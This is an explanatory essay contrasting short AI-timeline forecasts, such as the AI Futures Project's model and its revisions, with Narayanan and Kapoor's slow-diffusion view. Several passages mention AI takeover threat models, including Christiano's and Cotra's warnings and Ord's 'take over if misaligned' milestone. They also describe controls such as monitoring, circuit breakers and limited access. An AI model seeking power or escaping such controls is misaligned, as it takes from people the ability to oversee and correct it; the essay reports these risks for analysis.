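# The disagreement between short-timelines and economic-diffusion views of AI progress

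## What the two schools disagree about

Researchers, economists and company leaders disagree by decades about when artificial intelligence will change the economy. On the short-timelines view, AI will take only a few years to automate AI research and then most intellectual work. On the diffusion view, AI's effects will unfold over decades, because firms and public bodies adopt technology slowly however capable the models are. Diffusion means the spread of a technology into actual use, so it includes a hospital buying a diagnostic model and reorganising its staff around it, but not a laboratory demonstration of the model.

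The best-known proponents of the short-timelines view are Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's forecasting group. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, hold the diffusion view. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes their forecast as a "longer, smoother path to powerful AI". Both sides think AI matters, but they disagree about how soon and how abruptly it might become transformative, meaning that it changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

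### Two dates in one word

Both sides state their views as timelines, which forecast when AI will either reach a stated capability or have a stated effect. People often don't say which of the two they mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, 2026) separates three successive moments: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when companies build it into widely used products and workflows; and when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. Computer scientists usually forecast the first moment, and economists the third. So a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

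The diffusion gap is the time between AI becoming able to do a kind of work and AI doing much of it. For each kind of work, the date of the economic effect is the date AI becomes able to do it plus the gap.

In a hypothetical case, one forecaster, Ruth, expects AI that can do most office work to arrive in 2028 and the economic effect to follow 15 years later. Another, Tomas, expects the same AI in 2040 and the economic effect 3 years later. Both put the economic effect in 2043, so a pollster who asked them only about jobs or growth would record them as agreeing.

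Ruth and Tomas disagree about much of what a government has to decide now. Ruth thinks that within two years a few companies will own systems that might help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, while employment figures still look ordinary. She wants safety tests, security around the models and rules on access in place before 2028. She thinks retraining schemes can wait a little, since she expects jobs to change over fifteen years. Tomas would call much of this premature, because his forecast leaves fourteen years to train researchers and build institutions. But he has more reason than Ruth to worry about workers, because he expects the whole adjustment to happen over three years, and a welfare system can take longer to redesign.

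Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want developments in capability to guide safety and security measures, since dangerous abilities can matter before wide deployment, but they think labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects. Waiting for those effects suits Ruth's forecast much better than Tomas's, in which little time remains once they are visible. Economic statistics would not settle the disagreement soon, because Ruth and Tomas both expect modest effects on output in 2032. Only direct tests of what AI can do would distinguish their forecasts for that year.

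In *My AI Opinions*, published in Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander forecasts AI capability and diffusion separately. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that the diffusion gap, the time from that point until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs, will be less than 3 years, and a 50% chance that it will be less than 10. His forecasts assume no catastrophe such as nuclear war and no international pause on AI research.

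The two halves of the forecast rest on different kinds of evidence, so it helps to consider them separately. For capability, Alexander relies mainly on the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. He would expect earlier dates if AI speeds up AI research, and later ones if models cannot learn continuously on the job or if compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, runs short around 2028. For the gap, he starts from the personal computer, which he estimates took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He cuts this to ten because AI has so far spread faster than the PC did. AI might shorten the gap further by doing the work of the IT department that a firm would otherwise have to hire. Regulation might lengthen it, although he estimates that it delayed Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by only about five years.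 The gap is the weaker half of the forecast because it relies on one precedent and a rough adjustment, and he himself calls ten years a naive estimate.

Alexander's two medians add up to 2044, but medians of forecasts this lopsided can't simply be added. The scenario he thinks most likely is faster, with the capability arriving in 2031 and AI doing more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. He also gives even odds that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow within four years of the first milestone. That is shorter than his ten-year median for adoption, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before offices have finished adopting human-level AI.

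### The present range of dates

The wording of a survey question alone can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues at RAND cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". They attribute the later date partly to economic deployment, but they also list the 69-year difference among the effects of framing, so it should not be read as an estimate of the diffusion gap.

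The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding and unusually explicit definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when most panellists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

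Because the forecast is conditional, a single person who held the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would put it at 50% only for a date between 2050 and 2065.

These are still dates for a capability, because the definition includes a price and a commercial release but doesn't require anyone to use the system. When the institute asked about effects, experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and a further 35% chance that it will be greater. They therefore think AI is likely to matter a great deal a decade before the median date for AGI. Weaker systems can spread before there is one that can do everything.

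On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecasts in October 2026 were far earlier, at September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general AI system. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the weak version requires one unified system that can, among other things, solve the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance test, from a picture, explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explain how it works. A system could meet these criteria without any immediate change at any employer. Sarma and colleagues suspect that such forecasts generally come out earlier because their criteria have to be checkable.

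The Metaculus forecasts also change quickly. In October 2025, users' median date for the first general AI system was June 2033. A year later, their median was more than two and a half years earlier. The median for weakly general AI was June 2028 as recently as June 2026. A shift to earlier dates does not prove that the forecasts are accurate, since the site's users once expected weakly general AI in January 2026, which has passed.

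The shortest forecasts come from company leaders. In January 2025 Amodei thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that would double the rate of scientific and technological progress.

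| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI announced | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | First general AI system announced | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 2027 to 2045 (middle 50%) |
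| Ord, Forethought | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away (middle 80%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most panellists agree that AGI, as the institute defines it, exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 (middle 50%) |

A forecaster's median does not show how uncertain they are. Forethought gives 2030 as Kokotajlo's median for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at almost all intellectual work, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord concludes that a policymaker who hears only "four years" is misled. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts of the institute's panel, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.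 A good part of the distance between the schools is therefore uncertainty they share. Still, the great majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

Prominent forecasters also change their forecasts. FutureSearch records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. In August, their group reported "slightly shorter" timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

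Much of this revision is based on one measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds at the stated rate. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours may finish in minutes a task that takes a skilled person five hours, but it can't be relied on for such tasks because it fails half the time.

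Forecasters like the measure because they can extrapolate it. Going from five hours to a 40-hour working week takes three doublings. That would take 21 months at one doubling every seven months, roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025, or ten and a half months at twice that pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. These forecasts cover only capability on software tasks, not the diffusion gap.

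### More than two positions

The division into two schools is a simplification, because a person can combine any date for highly capable AI with any delay before it transforms the economy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect the capability to arrive late and explosive growth to follow. Those whom Sarma and colleagues call "economic skeptics" may expect very capable systems soon but not expect economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

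Observers disagree about what kind of dispute this is. In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about future capabilities, and that most economists and policy people at best take seriously what AI can already do. By contrast, *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the dispute to rival beliefs about the history of technological change, which expertise in machine learning cannot settle. It also describes the sceptics as having little in common beyond doubting that AI can or will meet the high expectations for it.

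Mowshowitz is right that the two halves of a forecast affect each other, because anyone who expects AI to do the work of installing AI has a reason to expect a short gap. His diagnosis fails for the economic sceptics, who can grant the capability and still expect delay. Fisher and Severini's account best fits the disagreement about the gap, much of which is about how electricity and computers spread. It fits the disagreement about capability less well, because people can test models. Outsiders easily misread these positions. Alexander supposed that researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, held late timelines mostly because they think diffusion is very hard, then added a note that someone at Epoch had told him otherwise.

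Four questions separate the short-timelines view from the diffusion view.

1. Can AI research speed itself up without more chips? Holders of the short-timelines view expect recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Critics reply that researchers also need compute for their experiments, and that clever software does not supply it. The answer mainly moves the capability date.
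2. Do benchmark results carry over to real work? If they do, the capability date is close to where the trend lines put it. If tests leave out the hard parts of a job, AI that can do the whole job is further off than its scores suggest.
3. How fast do firms and public bodies take up AI, and does their output rise when they do? This decides the length of the diffusion gap, and whether AI that runs its own installation could shorten it.
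4. How far do chips, electricity and money limit the pace? Any of them could become a bottleneck, an input that stays scarce and so limits total output however cheap the other inputs become. A shortage would delay both dates, since companies need chips and power to train a more capable model and again to run enough copies of it to do half of the world's office work.

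## The case for short timelines

People with short timelines expect AI companies to automate their own work before anyone else's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its forecasting model, divides this process into stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder (AC), an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Under the model's more exact definition, an AC placed in a present-day company could do all the coding as productively as the human coders could without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's compute.

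A company with an automated coder still needs people to decide what to try. The group calls this judgement "research taste", the skill of setting a research direction, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, and ten of them usually yield an improvement. An automated coder might let the staff prepare 1,000 experiments a month, but the chips could still run only 100. AI with better taste might pick 100 experiments of which 20 succeed, and research would go twice as fast on the same chips.

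The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can replace the best humans in all parts of AI research. After that, the group expects recursive self-improvement to produce top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at almost all intellectual work. It expects superintelligence, which is far better than any human, to follow eventually.

The step from AI research to all other intellectual work is the least developed part of the argument. The group calls its conversion of research ability into general ability "very rough". It answers doubts about today's methods by arguing that automated researchers could work on whatever the models still do badly. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought two weaknesses especially plausible: models do not learn continuously on the job, and they need far more data than people do. He was not sure a company would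 have to fix either before automating research. It could instead collect lessons from all its deployed agents, update its models regularly and quickly build training environments for new tasks. Once research had sped up, he expected the deeper problems to be solved soon afterwards.

Slow adoption elsewhere matters little to this argument, because AI companies can use their own models before releasing them, and their researchers already do most of their work on computers. In November 2026, the magazine Mother Jones reported that many OpenAI employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that some Anthropic researchers hand ten ideas at once to AI agents to build and test.

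On this view, hospitals could take 15 years to adopt AI while AI research advanced rapidly. Adoption still matters indirectly, because revenue from customers helps pay for chips. A company whose products sold poorly would have less compute for experiments, and in the group's model, slower compute growth leads to later dates.

### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A company can raise it by buying more chips or by finding methods that get the same performance from fewer chips. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, then simulate how fast a leading company would reach that amount. They run many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a range of dates as well as a median.

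At first the group set the requirement with time horizons alone. They guessed what horizon an automated coder would have and extended METR's trend to that point. By August 2026 they saw serious weaknesses in this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. The group therefore added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives to time horizons.

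Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus one and, in the simplest version, assume that it doubles at a constant rate. In August Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the arrival of an automated coder in the spring of 2028.

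The starting uplift is very uncertain. One METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was biased downward, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. If Kokotajlo's other two values stay the same, a starting uplift of 1.2 moves the arrival of the automated coder to spring 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

For the revenue anchor, the forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They extend that relation and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. They give this anchor less weight than uplift because that revenue is harder to guess.

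All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three. The authors admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing values.

After the automated coder arrives, the dates of later milestones depend mainly on how scarce compute for experiments is, how good AI's research taste already is, and whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's December 2025 parameter values, better taste alone made each round of improvement faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In the others, the company would need more compute or better coding to keep accelerating.

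### An illustration of the horizon method

Suppose that the 50% time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and that an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 125-fold, which is about seven doublings. The table shows how long that would take at two rates of growth, and how long it would take to reach three working years instead.

| Required horizon | Doublings | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
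|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 8.6 | 34 months (January 2029) | 60 months (March 2031) |

Tripling the requirement delays the date by six months at the faster rate and by eleven at the slower one. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median requirement by the same factor, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The doubling time matters more in this example, since shortening it from seven months to four brings the date forward by almost two years.

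The group also expects the trend to steepen, because it thinks AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. AI's horizon would then be infinite, and a quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 21 months, in December 2027, and grows without limit as the 40th month, July 2029, approaches.

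Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast depended heavily on whether the trend steepened. Under his settings, the automated coder would arrive in 2029 if the trend steepened and in 2034 if the doubling time stayed constant. When he used the faster recent pace of one doubling about every four months, even a constant doubling time gave 2030.

The date also depends on the success rate required. The group defines its requirement by the 80% horizon, and a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so the starting point is below 16 hours. A reader commenting on the *Q1 2026 timelines update* extended the 80% trend at one doubling every 125 days and reached a one-month horizon only in February 2029. In the illustration above, the 50% horizon passes one working month (167 hours) in the spring of 2027 at the faster rate.

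### How the forecasts have moved

The group has repeatedly published new dates since April 2025. Its two best-known forecasters gave these medians, though not always for the same milestone. The group previously used "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than "automated coder".

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
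| December 2025 | AC: 2030; SAR: 2031 | AC: mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 | AC: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR: end of 2028 | SAR: about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR: 2027 | SAR: 2027 |

The series begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. The scenario is faster than its authors' median forecasts. Alexander, a co-author, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that during the writing, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Alexander put his own median in the late 2020s or early 2030s and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

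In December 2025 the group pushed back its median date for full coding automation by about three to five years. Most of the change came from improvements to the model, with less from new evidence. With Lifland's median settings, the model's date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model ignored diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated how much intermediate systems would help. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and accounting for the compute that experiments need added another. Revised estimates, mostly of the horizon trend, added the last year.

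By April 2026, AI coding had progressed faster than the group expected. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The April update lists their previous forecasts as late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland, slightly earlier than the dates in the December text.

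The August update brought dates forward only slightly. Its forecasts assume that companies move as fast as they technically can and that governments don't intervene to slow them. But the group also now included the time a company needs to retrain its models with new algorithms, which it had previously left out, and this made a very fast progression from automated coding to superintelligence less likely.

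The November update was a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a SAR will probably arrive during 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters want one. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI.

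They infer from this that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. A reconstruction of *AI 2027* with their model reaches that level only around April 2027, 凤凰网 reports, so reality would be about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

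The authors then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways. Keeping only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027, and also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave a later median. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027. Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

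The research-taste estimate assumes that automation will not speed up progress any further. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 therefore does not depend entirely on a future feedback loop, although it does depend on the recent pace of progress continuing.

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it seems, because several of them use data from one company, and Anthropic withheld the most important evidence behind METR's findings. METR also said it would not be surprised by an acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. At the low end, if AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, it would have sped up progress only about 1.24-fold. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones.

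### How *AI 2027* compares with events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. They calculated the pace of progress on each quantity relative to the scenario, and the aggregate was about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At 65%, a year in the scenario takes about 18 months, and the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

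Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before combining them into their main score. Averaging the predictions individually gave 75%, which they considered a worse indicator. New data had raised the main score to about 75% by July 2026, and in August they put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the uplift from AI had reached only 17% of the predicted level. That uplift matters most, because the loop that is supposed to speed up research barely starts if AI gives researchers little help.

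In reply, the AI Futures Project blamed its starting estimate. When its members wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a study in which AI slowed developers down, so they assumed too much uplift in early 2025. Their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025. On this account, uplift grew during the year but ran most of a year behind the scenario. One of the scenario's authors also noted that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI valuable, but it does not measure how much AI speeds up research.

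Other wrong predictions were more about politics than speed. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. It also predicted that the leading American company would have a lead of three to nine months, but the real lead was at most two months.

The November update puts AI's contribution to progress ahead of the scenario, although a closely related measure was the scenario's worst result in February. Both findings could be right, since the February grades stop at the end of 2025 and METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025. But the comparisons use different measures and evidence, so it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from AI and how much from the change of method until someone measures uplift the same way over time.

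### What the revisions reveal

The group moved its dates later during 2025, but between December 2025 and November 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for a SAR about four years earlier. These revisions show that the dates are highly sensitive to quantities nobody has measured well, especially present uplift, the future doubling time and the skill level full automation requires. A plausible change to any one of them can shift the result by a year or more.

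The group replies that it never asked anyone to trust the model completely. It says that only some of the values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, which users can replace on its website. It had also said that it would revise in both directions. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, because critics can see which assumption produced a date and dispute that assumption, but it does not make the date more reliable.

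In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Eleven months later, he expected a SAR, a more demanding system, during 2027, near the early end of that range. Either his earlier range gave too little weight to fast progress, or he has reacted too strongly to METR's report.

Another forecaster with short timelines also revised their forecasts in both directions. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* moved back towards expecting faster progress. The forecaster had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check to be about four times as long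 as on METR's tasks, and now estimated that they were about 20 times as long. The AI Futures Project's modelling mistakes therefore cannot explain all of the reversals.

The recent record of forecasters gives the short-timelines view some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. By his estimate, advances that the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. These results are evidence against dismissing short forecasts as hype, but they cover a brief period and provide little evidence about the harder milestones ahead. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that AI's performance on real research tasks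 inside OpenAI has improved far more slowly than such forecasts imply.

### What other proponents forecast

Amodei and Anthropic have given a date for a capability close to TED-AI. In March 2025, the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. The company often calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found the prediction implausibly early, though Redwood's own forecasts are short by most standards.

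In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, warned that AI could soon cause a catastrophe. Speaking for himself, he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He also saw a "material risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months, thezvi records in *AI #194*. He gave no median date for any capability and attached no number to either phrase, so a person could agree with him while thinking that neither event is likely.

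Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that if AI systems had gone through the feedback loop, they could easily overpower human civilization in a conflict. She also agreed that the debate urgently needs much more and much better evidence. Her 2020 forecast, based on comparisons with the human brain, had a median of 2050 for transformative AI.

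Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra spoke within weeks of METR's report, so their warnings do not independently confirm one another. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks some people have since moved their dates too far. He takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously but puts the chance of a SAR that year somewhat below 50%. If companies do nothing to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

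## The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI may be transformative, but only over decades, even if the models improve very quickly. They first set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

"AI as Normal Technology" objects to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean that AI is minor or that its effects are easy to predict. The paper describes present-day AI as a tool, predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommends that people keep control of it as they would of any other tool. It argues that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

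A reader can accept the description and doubt the prediction. The prescription also makes the prediction harder to test. If companies handed whole businesses to autonomous AI, the authors could say that society had chosen badly rather than that they had misjudged the technology. They call their forecast a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

### Four stages between a model and its effects

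Narayanan and Kapoor adapt their mechanism from the theory of how innovations spread and divide the process into four stages. Narayanan illustrated the stages in a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software engineering | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
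| Methods | Discovering the principles of electromagnetism | Better language models | Hardware costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | Learning from real use, where errors are costly |
| Early adoption | Factory owners replace steam power but keep the old layout | Engineers learn when to rely on an agent and how to check it | Habits and ways of working |
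| Adaptation | Factories rebuilt around the production line | Perhaps customers write their own software and need fewer software companies | Organisation, training, hiring and law |

Adaptation is the slowest stage, and Narayanan says it has not really started even in software engineering. He admits that his example of what it might involve is a guess.

A hypothetical example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor worry so little about the speed of AI research. Suppose that in one industry the methods take two years, the products three, early adoption five and adaptation 15, for a total of 25 years. If AI research became instantaneous, the industry would save only two years. If AI also halved the other three stages, it would save another eleven and a half. Real stages overlap and affect one another, so their lengths don't simply add up, but the example illustrates the disagreement. Narayanan and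 Kapoor think their argument holds however much methods accelerate, while their critics think sufficiently capable AI would shorten the later stages too.

### Why the later stages are slow

Organisations adopt new methods very slowly where mistakes can ruin lives. In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these systems used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will behave outside its tests.

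The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Past records included those prescriptions, but a doctor who still needs a warning has not yet written one. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration exist partly to catch such failures, and their checks take time.

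Some knowledge also comes only from real-world use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar feedback loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because the developers couldn't safely put many more cars on the road at each round. Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers are less dangerous than mistakes in driving, but they still do enough harm to slow the learning.

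Much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit, meaning that its staff have never written it down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Developers may have to repeat this learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, while privacy rules stop them from pooling the data. Gaining new scientific knowledge can be slower still if it requires drug trials or experiments with economic policy, because societies have good reasons to limit how much they speed these up.

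"AI as Normal Technology" uses electrification as its main historical precedent. It cites the economic historian Paul David, who wrote that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners who merely replaced the engine gained little. The large gains came when owners realised that electric power could be delivered wherever it was needed, which let them arrange the machines in the order of production. This required new buildings and new ways of training, hiring and managing workers, which firms could only discover by experiment. Steam had also been slow to raise productivity. Summarising the work of the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, the IMF (2025) says that the gains from steam came after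 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

These precedents are good evidence that buying a technology is different from reorganising work around it, but weaker evidence about how long the reorganisation must take with AI. Unlike an electric motor, AI may be able to help with the reorganisation by proposing a floor plan, writing a training manual or helping a manager compare designs. The reorganisation would still have to wait for workers to retrain and legislatures to change laws, so the precedents apply best where the delay comes from people having to agree.

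Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects is that the set of economically valuable tasks keeps changing. When a technology automates a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that is still scarce. AI that could do every job of 2025 might therefore be unable to do every job of 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that machines will not take over a large part of the economy all at once.

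### Capability and power

The essay also distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A model might plan a company's finances better than any accountant, but it can't move money unless someone gives it access to the bank account.

On this account, AI systems would gain power as they became more capable, and those with enough power would then escape human control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can stop more capable systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which means giving AI aims that do not conflict with ours. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they want to prevent that growth from giving AI more power. They would use audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, and limits that give software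 only the access its task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it.

They think market forces will bring about most of this, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This argument is most convincing for errors that hurt the firm or its customers. They acknowledge from the history of steamboats, mines and meatpacking that firms have often cut corners when the harm fell on others, and they want regulation for those cases.

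They also doubt that AI will leave humans far behind at most tasks. Modern people can do vastly more than their distant ancestors with almost the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another of those tools, so they compare AI working alone with people who use AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the limit that chance allows in both cases. They discount an experiment on whether models could talk people into giving up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate anyway. But the persuasion claim is hard to test more strictly, because researchers can't ethically ask volunteers for a much more harmful sacrifice.

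### Why AGI would not be a milestone

*AGI is not a milestone*, published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter in May 2025, uses the same reasoning to reject AGI as a milestone and contrasts it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, because a bomb either explodes or does not, and the bomb's use had immediate effects on the war. The essay argues that AGI has neither a clear threshold nor immediate effects.

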